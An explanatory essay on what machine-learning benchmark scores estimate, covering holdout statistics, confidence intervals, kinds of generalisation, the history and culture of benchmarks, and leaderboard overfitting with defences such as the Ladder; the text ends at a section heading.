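# What benchmark-driven evaluations of generalisation in machine learning measure

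## What does a benchmark score estimate?

A machine learning model is a program that learns a task from examples rather than from rules that a programmer writes out. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are shared tasks with fixed data, a metric and usually a public ranking. Readers often take a high benchmark score as a sign that a model generalises, meaning that it copes with cases it did not learn from. Statistical theory supports that reading for new examples from the same source as the test data, under conditions that real benchmarks meet only approximately. For examples from other sources, a score is at best indirect evidence.

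### The parts of a benchmark

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, divide a benchmark into four parts: a learning problem, which defines what the model has to predict; a dataset split into training and evaluation sets; a metric; and a public leaderboard that ranks models by score. Their example is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers derived in the 1990s from US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) data.

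The learning problem in MNIST is to name the digit, from 0 to 9, in a grey image. The usual version has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 pixels square. The metric is accuracy, the share of test images that the model names correctly, or the error rate, the share it gets wrong. The leaderboard was a list of results that Yann LeCun, one of the dataset's creators, kept on his personal website. Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) reprints a snapshot from February 1999, in which error rates ran from 12.0% for a simple linear classifier down to 0.7% for a combination of neural networks. Current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy, or about 13 errors on the 10,000 test images.

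The score is meaningful because the data are split into training and test sets. A program that only stored the 60,000 training images with their labels would make no mistakes on those images but would be useless on new handwritten digits. Developers may therefore use the training set however they like, but the score comes only from the held-out test set, which is not used in training.

### From the score to the expected error

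Call the model $f$ and the test set $D_e$. Each test example is a pair: an input $x_i$ (the image) and a correct label $y_i$ (the digit). The metric $\ell$ compares the model's answer with the label. In digit recognition it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The *empirical error* is the average over the test set:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|}\sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in D_e} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

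A model that misreads 80 of the 10,000 MNIST test images has an empirical error of 0.8%. That number is a plain fact about 10,000 particular images. Few people care about those images for their own sake, since the correct labels are already known. The quantity of interest is the *expected error*, the model's average error over the whole distribution that supplied the test examples:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{X,Y}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$$

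Here $(X,Y)$ is a random example from that distribution. We can't compute $R(f)$ directly because we have only a sample from the distribution. A benchmark score estimates the expected error from that sample, as an opinion poll estimates the views of the electorate from the people it surveys. Statisticians call this the holdout method, and Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together make it valid.

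**The test data are independent of the model.** The most obvious violation is training on the test set. A model that had memorised all 10,000 test images would have an empirical error of zero, regardless of its error on new digits. A less obvious violation is adaptivity, where earlier scores on a test set guide the design of later models. Some adaptivity is tolerable, but it widens the margin of error that can be guaranteed in theory.

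**The test examples are independent draws from one distribution.** No test can confirm this assumption directly. It works more as a guideline for collecting data, and it also limits the population to which the estimate applies. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) traced MNIST's images to the people who wrote them. The first 5,001 test images come from high-school students, and the other 4,999 come from 48 employees of the US Census Bureau, about a hundred digits each. An MNIST score therefore estimates the expected error on a half-and-half mixture of student and employee handwriting, scaled and centred in a particular way, which is not exactly what any post office receives. The draws are not independent either, since one person's sevens resemble each other, although Yadav and Bottou note that the employees' digits are very clean and add little to the total error.

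This condition applies only to the test set. NIST had originally taken its training digits from the employees and its test digits from the students, whose writing was harder to read. If a model is trained on the first group and tested on the second, its score is still a fair estimate of its error on student handwriting. MNIST's creators mixed the groups to make the training and test data alike, so that the score would reflect *same-distribution generalisation*, meaning good performance on new examples from the same source as the training data.

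**The sample is large enough.** The required size depends on how precise the user needs the score to be, and can be calculated using sampling theory.

### How precise is a score?

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 test items correctly. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard calculation for language-model tests. For items that are simply right or wrong, the standard error of an average score $\bar{s}$ on $n$ items is

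$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{1000}} \approx 0.0095$$

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 1.9 percentage points, on either side of the score, so the model's expected accuracy plausibly lies between 88.1% and 91.9%. The 95% means that if researchers drew many fresh sets of 1,000 items and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the expected accuracy.

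Because $n$ is under a square root, halving the interval takes four times as many items. At the same 90% accuracy, MNIST's 10,000 images would give an interval of plus or minus 0.6 points, while HumanEval, a popular test of Python programming with 164 problems, would give plus or minus 4.6. Many gaps between neighbours on a leaderboard are smaller than that.

The formula rests on an approximation that fails at the extremes. A model with 1,000 right answers out of 1,000 would get an interval of zero width, which is absurd. A more cautious tool is Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any sample size and any distribution:

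$$P\left(|\hat{R}(f)-R(f)| \geq \varepsilon\right) \leq 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

For 1,000 items and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of plus or minus 4.3 points. If developers fix $k$ models before anyone looks at a test set of $n$ items, the largest error among all $k$ estimates grows only with $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$. A thousand models on the same 1,000 items would need a margin of 7.3 points, less than twice the margin for one. This result requires the models to be fixed beforehand, a condition that competition on a public benchmark violates.

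What the interval of 1.9 points covers is the luck of the draw: another 1,000 items from the same source would have been a little easier or harder for this model. It also covers any randomness in the model's own answers. Language models often choose their words partly at random and may get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. Miller separates these two contributions. Write the score on item $i$ as $s_i = x_i + \epsilon_i$, where $x_i$ is the model's average score on that item over many runs and $\epsilon_i$ is the chance variation around it. The variance of the overall score is then

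$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{n}$$

with $\sigma_i^2$ the variance of $\epsilon_i$. Running each question several times shrinks the second term and leaves the first alone. In Miller's illustration, where the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, unlimited reruns remove at most two thirds of the variance. The rest comes from having these questions and no others.

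Whether that remainder matters depends on what the score is used for. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST publication by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, performance on the fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, performance on all the similar questions that could have been included. If a model always gives the same answers, 900 correct out of 1,000 is a benchmark accuracy of exactly 90%, with no uncertainty, but the estimate of generalized accuracy still has the full uncertainty of 1.9 points. According to NIST's announcement of the work, *New Report*, some pairs of language models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions. Anyone who reads a score as evidence of generalisation is making a claim about generalized accuracy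 and needs the wider interval.

Even the wider interval can be far too narrow when items come in groups. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage tends to get them all wrong. Miller recalculated the standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages. The simple formula gave 0.44 points, and a version that allows for the grouping gave 1.34, about three times as much. In the extreme case, a model gets all the questions on a passage right or all of them wrong, so the effective sample size is the number of passages. If the 1,000 items in the example were ten questions on each of 100 passages, the interval could be as wide as plus or minus 5.9 points.

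The interval does not account for test items that leaked into training, wrong labels, or differences between the test data and the data the model will be used on. It misses wrong labels because the expected error counts any disagreement with a label, even when the label is wrong. Adding nine thousand items from the same source would narrow the interval to 0.6 points without reducing any of these errors. A narrow interval is therefore weak grounds for confidence in a model, because it shows only that one quantity is well estimated, not that it is the quantity the user needs.

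### Four senses of generalisation

Researchers use the word "generalisation" for several different achievements, and much confusion about benchmarks comes from conflating them. For a model trained on MNIST to read handwritten digits, the easiest is reading new digits from the same mixture of writers, scanned in the same way. A harder one is handling *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it is later used on. The new digits might be photographed with a phone, for example, or written by people who cross their sevens. Transfer to other tasks, such as reading letters or adding up a handwritten column of figures, is harder still. The most demanding is handling tasks unlike any the model has seen before, such as working out the rules of an invented script from a few examples.

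Published schemes divide this range differently. *Generalization in neural networks* (Rohlfs, 2022) lists six levels: samples, distributions, domains, tasks, modalities (such as moving from images to sound) and scopes, which cover complex applications that need an understanding of meaning. Rohlfs concedes that authors use these terms in overlapping ways. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) distinguishes three degrees. *Local* generalisation is the ability to handle new points from a known distribution. *Broad* generalisation extends this to a wide category of tasks and environments, including situations the designers could not foresee, and *extreme* generalisation to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones.

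The two schemes differ in how much human help they allow. In Rohlfs's task generalisation, engineers may retrain or reconfigure a model for its new task, and what matters is how much of the old learning carries over. Chollet's broad generalisation requires the system to manage without further human help. A digit reader that learns letters after an engineer adds new output categories and a few examples would show task generalisation but not broad generalisation.

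Chollet also distinguishes between situations that are new to a model and situations that are new to its developers. If all goes well, the items in a held-out test set are new to the model. But the developers of a digit classifier, for example, knew from the start that every image would show one of ten digits, and could build that knowledge into the design. A task unlike any seen before has to be new to both the model and its developers, so an ordinary benchmark, which publishes its task in advance, cannot provide one.

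A score directly estimates only performance on new examples from the same source, because expected error is defined as an average over the distribution behind the test set. Two models that give identical answers on every image this distribution could produce will have the same expected error, and the same score on every test set drawn from it, however large, even if one is far worse on phone photographs. Hardt and Recht likewise conclude in *Patterns, predictions, and actions* that generalisation in the statistical sense is about more data from the same source, and that it gives no good reason to expect success on data from elsewhere. Finding out whether models that score well also tend to do well elsewhere requires empirical evidence beyond the score.

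Benchmark designers can test broader generalisation by holding out more than single examples. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), a study of AI agents trained by trial and error, distinguishes testing an agent on unseen tasks in an environment where it has trained from testing it in environments that played no part in its training. The second test is more ambitious, but its score still estimates performance only on further tasks in the test environments. To estimate performance in new environments in general, one has to treat the environments themselves as the sample. Few are publicly available, so the study trains in one at a time and tests on the others. A handful of environments chosen because they were available is a small and hardly random sample, even if each contains thousands of tasks.

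### Level and ranking

A leaderboard reports both the *level*, which is a model's score (such as 90%), and the *ranking*, which is the order of the models by score. One can be reliable when the other is not.

Part of the reason is statistical. Suppose a second model scores 92% on the same 1,000 items. Treating the two scores as separate measurements gives a difference of 2 points with a margin of plus or minus 2.5, so the ranking could be due to chance. But because the items are the same, those that both models get right or both get wrong don't show which model is better. If $n_{12}$ is the number of items that only the first model misses and $n_{21}$ the number that only the second misses, the standard error of the difference is roughly $\sqrt{n_{12}+n_{21}}/n$, where $n$ is the total number of items. With $n_{12}=25$ and $n_{21}=5$, the margin falls to 1.1 points and the second model is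 clearly ahead. With $n_{12}=70$ and $n_{21}=50$, the difference is still 2 points but the margin is 2.1, so the ranking remains in doubt. A given difference in score is therefore stronger evidence when the models tend to miss the same items. Yadav and Bottou calculate that on MNIST's 10,000 images a difference of four errors can be enough to establish that one classifier is worse than another, about a tenth of the difference needed for their separate error bars to stop overlapping. Four errors are enough only if nearly all the disagreements favour the same classifier, which readers can't check on a leaderboard that reports only error rates.

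Rankings can also stay the same on new data when accuracies change. If a new set of digits lowers every model's accuracy by 10 points, the published accuracies are wrong for the new data, but the ranking is unchanged. Hardt argues in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that accuracies on the image benchmarks of the 2010s did not replicate even on similar datasets, while rankings did to a surprising degree. He therefore regards rankings as the main scientific product of benchmarks. A researcher choosing between two designs may need only a reliable ranking, but a post office deciding whether to let a machine sort its mail needs to know the accuracy on its own envelopes, because even the best model on a leaderboard may misread too many of them.

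## How did shared benchmarks come to direct research?

Benchmark rankings matter most to people deciding what to work on next. No accepted theory predicts which machine learning method will do best on a new problem, so researchers, reviewers and funders look at rankings instead. A benchmark score estimates one model's expected error, but people who use rankings this way also assume that a method that wins on today's data will win on other problems, with more data and faster computers. That assumption has sometimes held very well and sometimes failed.

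### From punch cards to the Common Task Framework

In 1959 Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky of Bell Labs designed a scanner so they could compare methods of character recognition before anyone built a machine. They collected the 26 capital letters and 10 digits from each of 50 writers, 1,800 characters in all, and stored each on punch cards as a 12-by-12 grid of black and white cells. In *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, Hardt and Recht call this dataset the first machine learning benchmark.

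The data began to circulate because of a dispute. Highleyman and Kamentsky reported that they could not reproduce the results of Woody Bledsoe, a researcher at Sandia Labs. Bledsoe asked for the data, and Highleyman mailed him the cards. Bledsoe trained his method on 40 writers and tested it on the other 10, possibly the first use of a train-test split. It got about 60% of the characters wrong. Bledsoe blamed the small dataset and thought good performance might take 1,000 alphabets. Chao Kong Chow of the Burroughs Corporation used the same split and got an error rate of 41.7%. A team at the Stanford Research Institute later reduced the error to 31.7%, compared with 15.7% for human readers. If each group had scanned its own characters, nobody could have said whose method was better. But fewer than twenty copies of the data may ever have existed, and most researchers forgot about it.

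A poor test score ended an early line of research at Bell Labs. Highleyman (2017) recalls a digit recogniser that drew a linear boundary between each of the 45 possible pairs of digits. It correctly identified 73% of the test samples, and Bell Labs concluded that linear methods did not suit hand-printed numbers and ended the project. On the MNIST leaderboard of 1999, a pairwise linear classifier, a method of the same general kind, had an error rate of 7.6%. MNIST had far more training images, at a higher resolution, all scaled and centred, so much of the 27% error at Bell Labs probably came from the data rather than the method.

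Benchmarks became routine in the late 1980s, largely because DARPA, the US defence research agency, wanted them. Government agencies had grown reluctant to fund artificial intelligence because its results had often fallen short of what was promised. Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager, proposed stricter evaluation to address this. He enlisted NIST to create shared speech datasets and graded his programme by how well systems recognised the speech in them. One of these datasets, TIMIT, was first released on CD-ROM in December 1988. It contains recordings of 630 people reading ten sentences each, already divided into training and test sets.

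This way of organising research became known as the *Common Task Framework*. Everyone works on the same dataset, and an automatic procedure scores the results on held-out data (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, *Position*, 2026). The computational linguist Kenneth Church, quoted in Hardt and Recht's *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, thought the framework made funding possible because it was "glamour-and-deceit-proof" and let sponsors follow progress over time. It also changed daily work, as researchers who had objected to being tested twice a year began to test themselves every hour.

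In 1987 David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, began offering a collection of datasets for download. The UCI repository spread quickly because it let researchers compare their results with earlier ones on the same tasks. At a machine learning conference in 1995, Lorenza Saitta objected that the repository allowed researchers to publish dull papers about small gains from small variations on existing methods.

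### The ImageNet challenge

ImageNet is a large database of pictures labelled with nouns. Its creators collected candidate pictures from search engines and the photo site Flickr, and about 49,000 paid workers in 167 countries checked whether the pictures matched their labels. *Datasets*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, distinguishes this database from the yearly competition based on it, which ran from 2010 to 2017. In the competition's best-known task, a model had to assign pictures to 1,000 categories, 118 of them breeds of dog. The model could name five categories for each picture, and made an error if the correct one was not among them.

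The winning error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 3.57% in 2015. The largest single improvement came in 2012 from AlexNet, a neural network (a model made of layers of simple connected units) built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. Its error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. With 100,000 test images, the sampling error on either figure is below 0.3 percentage points, so luck cannot explain a gap of almost 11 points.

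The comparison with people was much less secure. In 2015 researchers announced that their model had surpassed human performance, which they took to be an error rate of 5.1%. That figure came from one person, who had practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500. A second person, with less practice, got 12% wrong. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, a more careful study later found that only models from 2020 were on a par with the best human labeller.

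Neural networks soon displaced other methods in image recognition and then in speech and language. In *Benchmarking Culture*, a summary of a talk he gave, Recht (2026) credits the ImageNet challenge with the field's present reliance on neural networks, though he jokes that he does not want to name a single cause. Lotfi and colleagues put more weight on large labelled datasets and on graphics processors, chips designed to draw images on screens that turned out to suit neural networks.

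These accounts are compatible, because ImageNet was a source of training data as well as a test. It gave entrants more than a million labelled images, and graphics processors made it practical to train a large network on them. The public ranking then showed doubters how far the network outperformed other methods. The 2012 result established that a large neural network beats the alternatives when it has this much data. It does not show whether researchers had been wrong to prefer other methods for the smaller datasets of the 1990s.

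### How a ranking steers work

A benchmark makes results comparable. If every laboratory gathered its own pictures, differences between the datasets would outweigh differences between the methods. Even when researchers rebuilt the ImageNet test set using the original procedure, all the models scored lower on the new version.

Comparability can also bring a neglected method to attention. From 2006 to 2009 the film-rental company Netflix ran a public competition, with a $1 million prize, to predict how subscribers would rate films. It drew 44,014 submissions from 5,169 teams. Many people credit the competition with the discovery that matrix factorisation works well for recommendations. This technique describes each film and each viewer by a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out in *Datasets* that researchers had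 proposed it for film recommendations as early as 1998. The Netflix leaderboard provided the first clear demonstration that it beat the usual approach of finding similar viewers or films.

A benchmark also makes it easier to build on other people's work. The statistician David Donoho, in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), uses the term *frictionless reproducibility* for the combination of shared data, shared code and competitive challenges. A newcomer can download the best existing method, change one part of it and find out at once whether the change helps. Donoho argues that frictionless reproducibility, rather than an approaching "AI singularity", is why progress in some computational fields has sped up so much over the past ten years.

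Small datasets make it even easier to take part. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt describes how developers tried out network designs on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and scaled up the promising ones to ImageNet. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10. Participants also need little knowledge of the subject. Researchers who set a record in Chinese-to-English translation may mention that none of them speaks Chinese, to show that they did not tailor the method to the language.

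Perhaps the most powerful effect of shared benchmarks is on what counts as a contribution. Freiesleben and Zezulka take from Hardt's book on benchmarks an "iron rule" of machine learning, under which a new method is judged mainly by whether it beats the best previous result on a relevant benchmark. Developers may use any technique, for any reason or none, and don't have to explain why it works.

The same rule gives little credit to some other kinds of work. Recht observes, for example, that a paper arguing that something cannot be predicted from the available data carries no weight in the field, since somebody may change the method slightly and succeed. Benchmarks also come to define the problems researchers work on. Orr and Kang (2024) find it almost impossible to think of a recognised machine learning task separately from the benchmarks that represent it. In the 2010s, progress in image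 classification largely meant progress on ImageNet's 1,000 categories, which included dog breeds.

### Which benchmarks do people use?

*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) examined the datasets used in machine learning papers between 2015 and 2020, based on records from Papers With Code, a website that linked papers to their data and results. Within the communities working on particular tasks, use became concentrated on fewer datasets. Researchers also often borrowed datasets that others had created for a different task. Across the field, more than half of all uses involved datasets from twelve institutions. Much of what researchers knew about how their methods compared therefore came from a narrow range of sources.

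More recently, *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) recorded every benchmark mentioned in the announcements of 139 models released in 2025 by 11 companies and institutes that build leading generative models. Of the 231 benchmarks it found, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in the announcement of only one model. The most frequently mentioned benchmark, a set of problems from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, appeared in 46.8% of announcements, the tenth most frequent in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%.

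This is compatible with concentration because the studies count different things. Koch and colleagues measured how often researchers used each dataset, so a heavily used dataset counted many times. In the 63.2% figure, each benchmark counts once, however popular it is. In 2025, a small core of popular tests coexisted with many rarely used ones. The variety of products probably explains some of the rare tests, because the 139 models include image, audio and video generators, for which a mathematics test would be pointless. Even so, a reader comparing two announcements will often find few tests that appear in both.

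Developers also disagreed about what the shared tests measure. LiveCodeBench is a programming benchmark and its creators present it as one, but only 53.7% of the announcements that cited it did so. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from coding to "cost-efficient intelligence". Readers could therefore draw different conclusions about generalisation from the same score.

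Developers increasingly write the tests as well. Of the people who created the 231 benchmarks, 43.9% worked in industry and 39.0% in academia. For benchmarks released in 2025, the shares were 49.3% and 33.0%. In 36 cases, a developer cited a benchmark it had helped create.

Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmarks in announcements have become narrative devices that serve marketing more than scientific comparison. Their counts are stronger evidence that the benchmarks do little for scientific comparison than that developers use them for marketing. They deliberately left out technical reports and model cards, which describe models in more detail, so a test missing from an announcement may appear there. They also argue that criticism hardly affects a benchmark's popularity, and give the example of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult expert questions. In July 2025 the research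 organisation FutureHouse reported that published research directly contradicted the answers to about 29% of the test's text-only chemistry and biology questions, yet more than 60% of the year's mentions came after that review. Developers did not abandon the test, but the criticism may still have had an effect, because nobody knows how many mentions there would have been without it.

Recht describes the same change from inside the field. In his account, OpenAI presented GPT-2 with fairly standard evaluations, GPT-3 with evaluations that were harder to pin down, and GPT-4 with what he calls a press release formatted like a paper, in which the company boasted of results on standardised human tests. He expects buyers to judge the value of such products by deciding whether to pay for them, and thinks no leaderboard will help them. His claim about leaderboards goes too far, since a buyer with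 a well-defined task can still learn something from a relevant test. But his history does show that a company announcing a model now chooses which results to show, whereas under Wayne's programme the funder chose the test and every participant had to take it.

### Do benchmarks drive out ideas that pay off later?

Critics of benchmark culture also worry about the research it prevents. Lotfi and colleagues build their argument on *exaptation*, a term from biology for a trait that evolved for one function and later became important for another. Some jaw bones of early mammals' ancestors, for example, became part of the middle ear. Ideas can also become important for a new purpose, but only if somebody keeps working on them while they seem uncompetitive. When one rule decides which work gets published and funded, ideas that do badly under it don't survive. Lotfi and colleagues call this loss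 an "exaptation tax".

Shared benchmarks plausibly steer researchers towards refining existing methods. To publish an unfamiliar approach, a researcher has to match the scores of methods that have had years of tuning, shared software and suitable hardware, which often means redoing much of that work. A small improvement to an existing method doesn't require this. Competing on scores also favours laboratories with large computing budgets, which can raise their scores simply by using more computation.

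The best-known case is the shift from neural networks to support vector machines (SVMs), which separate two classes by the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. Lotfi and colleagues write that SVMs looked stronger on the benchmarks of the late 1990s and early 2000s, and that the shift was reasonable at the time but ultimately misleading.

The surviving scores are less clear-cut. On the MNIST leaderboard of February 1999, the best neural network had an error rate of 0.7% and the best SVM 0.8%, a difference of ten images in 10,000. That ranking alone gave researchers no reason to leave neural networks, though SVMs and related methods did lead for a while in the early 2000s. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in *Datasets*, call SVMs "competitive" on the older benchmarks and give this as only one reason why interest in neural networks dwindled. SVMs also had a well-developed statistical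 theory and could be trained without getting stuck in misleading local solutions. If these advantages drew researchers away, benchmarks were less to blame than the essay suggests.

However, the benchmarks of the time were too small to show how much each method would gain from a million training images. Most datasets in the UCI repository were tables with a few hundred or a few thousand examples, and even MNIST is much smaller than ImageNet. A near-tie on small datasets was weak evidence about performance on large ones, and it did not justify a general conclusion about neural networks.

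In machine translation the delay was longer and its cause is harder to establish. Statistical systems, which choose a translation using probabilities estimated from existing translations, dominated the field for many years. Forcada and Ñeco proposed a neural approach in 1997, but neural systems only became competitive around 2014. Lotfi and colleagues argue that a new approach had to wait until data, computing power and training methods could let it win on benchmarks almost at once. They accept that benchmarks eventually confirmed the change, and do not claim that benchmarks prevented it.

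That history would look much the same if benchmarks had caused no delay. Neural translation in 1997 lacked the data and computers it needed, and more patient reviewing would not have changed that. Showing that benchmarks caused delay would require evidence of promising neural work that lost its funding or went unpublished because of its scores, and that would have led to progress with the data and computers then available. The essay gives no such evidence for translation. Its example from 2014, generative adversarial networks, is evidence against such a delay, because the conference accepted the paper that introduced this method of generating images even though the paper did not claim to beat existing methods and one reviewer doubted that it was strong enough.

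Defenders of benchmarks can reply that both neglected ideas succeeded because of benchmarks. Decades of argument had not settled whether neural networks were a dead end, but the ImageNet results persuaded most of the field within a few years that they were not. The Netflix competition's leaderboard also revived an older idea, matrix factorisation, which had attracted little notice for film recommendations. The alternatives have a poor record too. Before the late 1980s, AI research was more varied but had no shared standard of success, and Lotfi and colleagues themselves connect the lack of a standard with the field's cycles of hype and disappointment.

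The reply is a good argument against abolishing benchmarks, which Lotfi and colleagues do not want to do, but it is weaker evidence that little has been lost. The benchmark selected neural networks in 2012, but the idea had survived until then because a few researchers elsewhere kept working on it while it was out of favour. The known cases are also all successes, because an idea that disappeared for good leaves no record of what it might have achieved. The essay concedes this and compares the problem to conservation biology, where people protect species without knowing which will prove essential. It also cites evidence that the range of topics in AI research has stopped widening, though it accepts that industrial funding and the cost of computing may be partly responsible.

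The historical cases therefore support a modest version of the argument, that benchmark rankings can mislead about methods whose advantages appear only under conditions the benchmark does not include. Nobody knows how many good ideas have been lost this way. Lotfi and colleagues expect the danger to be greater in research on whether AI systems are safe, interpretable or aligned with human values, because people disagree about what counts as success there and no one has shown that the existing tests track it. One remedy they propose is for reviewers to rank conference submissions separately for novelty and for benchmark performance, and for the conference to accept the best from each list. If the worry about lost ideas is mistaken, this scheme would use some places in the programme that might have gone to higher-scoring methods.

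## Does reusing a test set spoil its scores?

Researchers use scores on shared benchmarks to decide what to try next. This breaks the holdout method's first condition, that the test data be independent of the model. In theory, the resulting error can be many times larger than an ordinary margin of error. Researchers who looked for this error in image recognition and data-science competitions found very little, but there is less evidence about small test sets and language models.

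Researchers routinely reuse test sets. Developers choose a model's *hyperparameters*, settings such as the number of layers or the learning speed, by trying many values and keeping the ones that score best. Benchmark organisers often withhold the official test labels, so researchers turn to a second labelled set. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) points out that researchers working on ImageNet and on GLUE, a collection of language tests, usually tune on that second set and then report results on the same examples.

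### How large could the error be?

Suppose first that developers fix $k$ models before anyone looks at the test set. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that any one score is wrong by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The chance that at least one of the $k$ scores is that wrong cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, a rule called the *union bound*:

$$P\left(\max_{1\leq i\leq k} |\hat{R}(f_i)-R(f_i)| \geq \varepsilon\right) \leq 2k\,e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

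Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the margin at 95% confidence:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(40k)}{2n}}$$

With 10,000 test items, the margin is 1.4 points for one model and 2.3 points for 1,000 models.

Competitors can choose each model after seeing earlier scores, but the argument still works if the union bound covers every model they might have submitted. A score on $n$ items can take $n+1$ values, and each value could lead a competitor to a different next model. After $k-1$ scores, there are up to $(n+1)^{k-1}$ candidates for the next submission. The logarithm of that number is about $k \log n$, compared with $\log k$ for a fixed list of models. The worst-case error therefore grows with $\sqrt{k/n}$, apart from a logarithmic factor. For 1,000 models and 10,000 items, $\sqrt{k/n}$ is 0.32, so the worst-case error is on the order of 30 percentage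 points.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack whose gain grows at this rate. In a hypothetical test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions with hidden answers, a participant who knows nothing about the subject submits 1,000 lists of random answers. Each list scores about 50%, give or take half a point. The participant keeps the lists that scored at least 50% and, for each question, takes the majority answer among them.

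The roughly 500 remaining lists are right on 50.4% of the questions on average, slightly better than chance. The majority vote combines these small advantages and scores about 57%, while the best single random list would typically score only 51.6%. On new questions the combined list would be right half the time, because the participant has learned only which guesses happened to suit this test. The gain of 7 points is smaller than 30 because $\sqrt{k/n}$ leaves out a constant factor, but it is still three times the margin for models fixed in advance.

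Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which the leaderboard used for scoring. The combined list scored well above chance on the leaderboard but no better than guessing on the other 8,000 labels. The attacker did not need to know which labels the leaderboard used. Honest participants sometimes do something similar when they merge only the models that happened to score well.

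### Leaderboards that reveal less

The attack works because every submission returns a precise score. Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, limits how often participants may submit and, to some extent, how many digits of the score they see. It also splits the test set in two. A public part supplies the scores during the competition, so the public ranking can still mislead. A private part, whose scores stay hidden until the end, decides the winners, and that ranking stays sound.

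The Ladder is a method for protecting the public ranking too. It works as follows:

1. The organiser chooses a step size $\eta$, such as one percentage point.
2. When a new model arrives, the organiser computes its error on the test set and compares it with the lowest error published so far.
3. If the new error is lower by more than $\eta$, the organiser publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of $\eta$.
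4. If not, the organiser publishes the old figure again.

Suppose the lowest published error is 20%. A participant whose model has an error of 19.4% sees only "20%" and can't tell whether their change helped a little or hurt. A model with an error of 18.7% lowers the published figure to 19%.

With steps of one point, the published error can fall at most about 100 times, however many models people submit. Every other reply repeats an earlier number. Far fewer histories are therefore possible, and the union bound has far fewer models to cover. In return the Ladder gives up accurate scores for most submissions. It aims only to keep the *leaderboard error* small, which is the largest gap at any time between the published figure $R_t$ and the true expected error of the best model so far:

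$$\max_{1\leq t\leq k}\left|\min_{1\leq i\leq t} R(f_i) - R_t\right|$$

Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable step size, this error is at most of order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, whatever strategy the participants use. For 10,000 items, their theorem gives a margin of about 16 points after 1,000 submissions and 19 points after a million. These margins are wide but hardly grow with the number of submissions. Blum and Hardt also prove that no leaderboard can guarantee an error below the order of $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$, even when developers fix all their models in advance.

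The Ladder did better in simulation than in the worst case. Under the random-list attack, a version that sets its own step size had no more error than luck alone would produce. When Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality, the Ladder's top ten differed from Kaggle's by only a few swapped places. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the replay is evidence that the Ladder does no harm, but it doesn't show that the contest needed it.

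*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a flaw in the original method that lets participants severely overfit the leaderboard when the test set is small. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, constructed an attack that strongly biases the same method. He also proposed a version that adds random noise to the comparisons and the published scores. Its worst-case error shrinks as $n^{-0.4}$ instead of $n^{-1/3}$.

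*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) applies the same principle to a single analyst, using a method called the *reusable holdout*. The analyst may use the training set freely but can reach the held-out data only through an algorithm. For each question, such as how accurate a model is, the algorithm compares the answers from the two sets. If they are close, it reports only that they are close. If they differ, the model has overfitted the training data, and the algorithm returns an answer with random noise added. This use of noise comes from *differential privacy*, a technique for publishing statistics that depend very little on any one person's record. Here it keeps the answers from depending much on any one test item. The number of questions the algorithm can answer reliably grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set,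 provided that the analyst does not overfit too often.

Most research benchmarks have no such protection, but Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers may follow the Ladder without knowing it, if they react only when a model clearly beats the previous best. Testing whether that has been enough to keep famous benchmarks usable requires fresh data.

### The rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets

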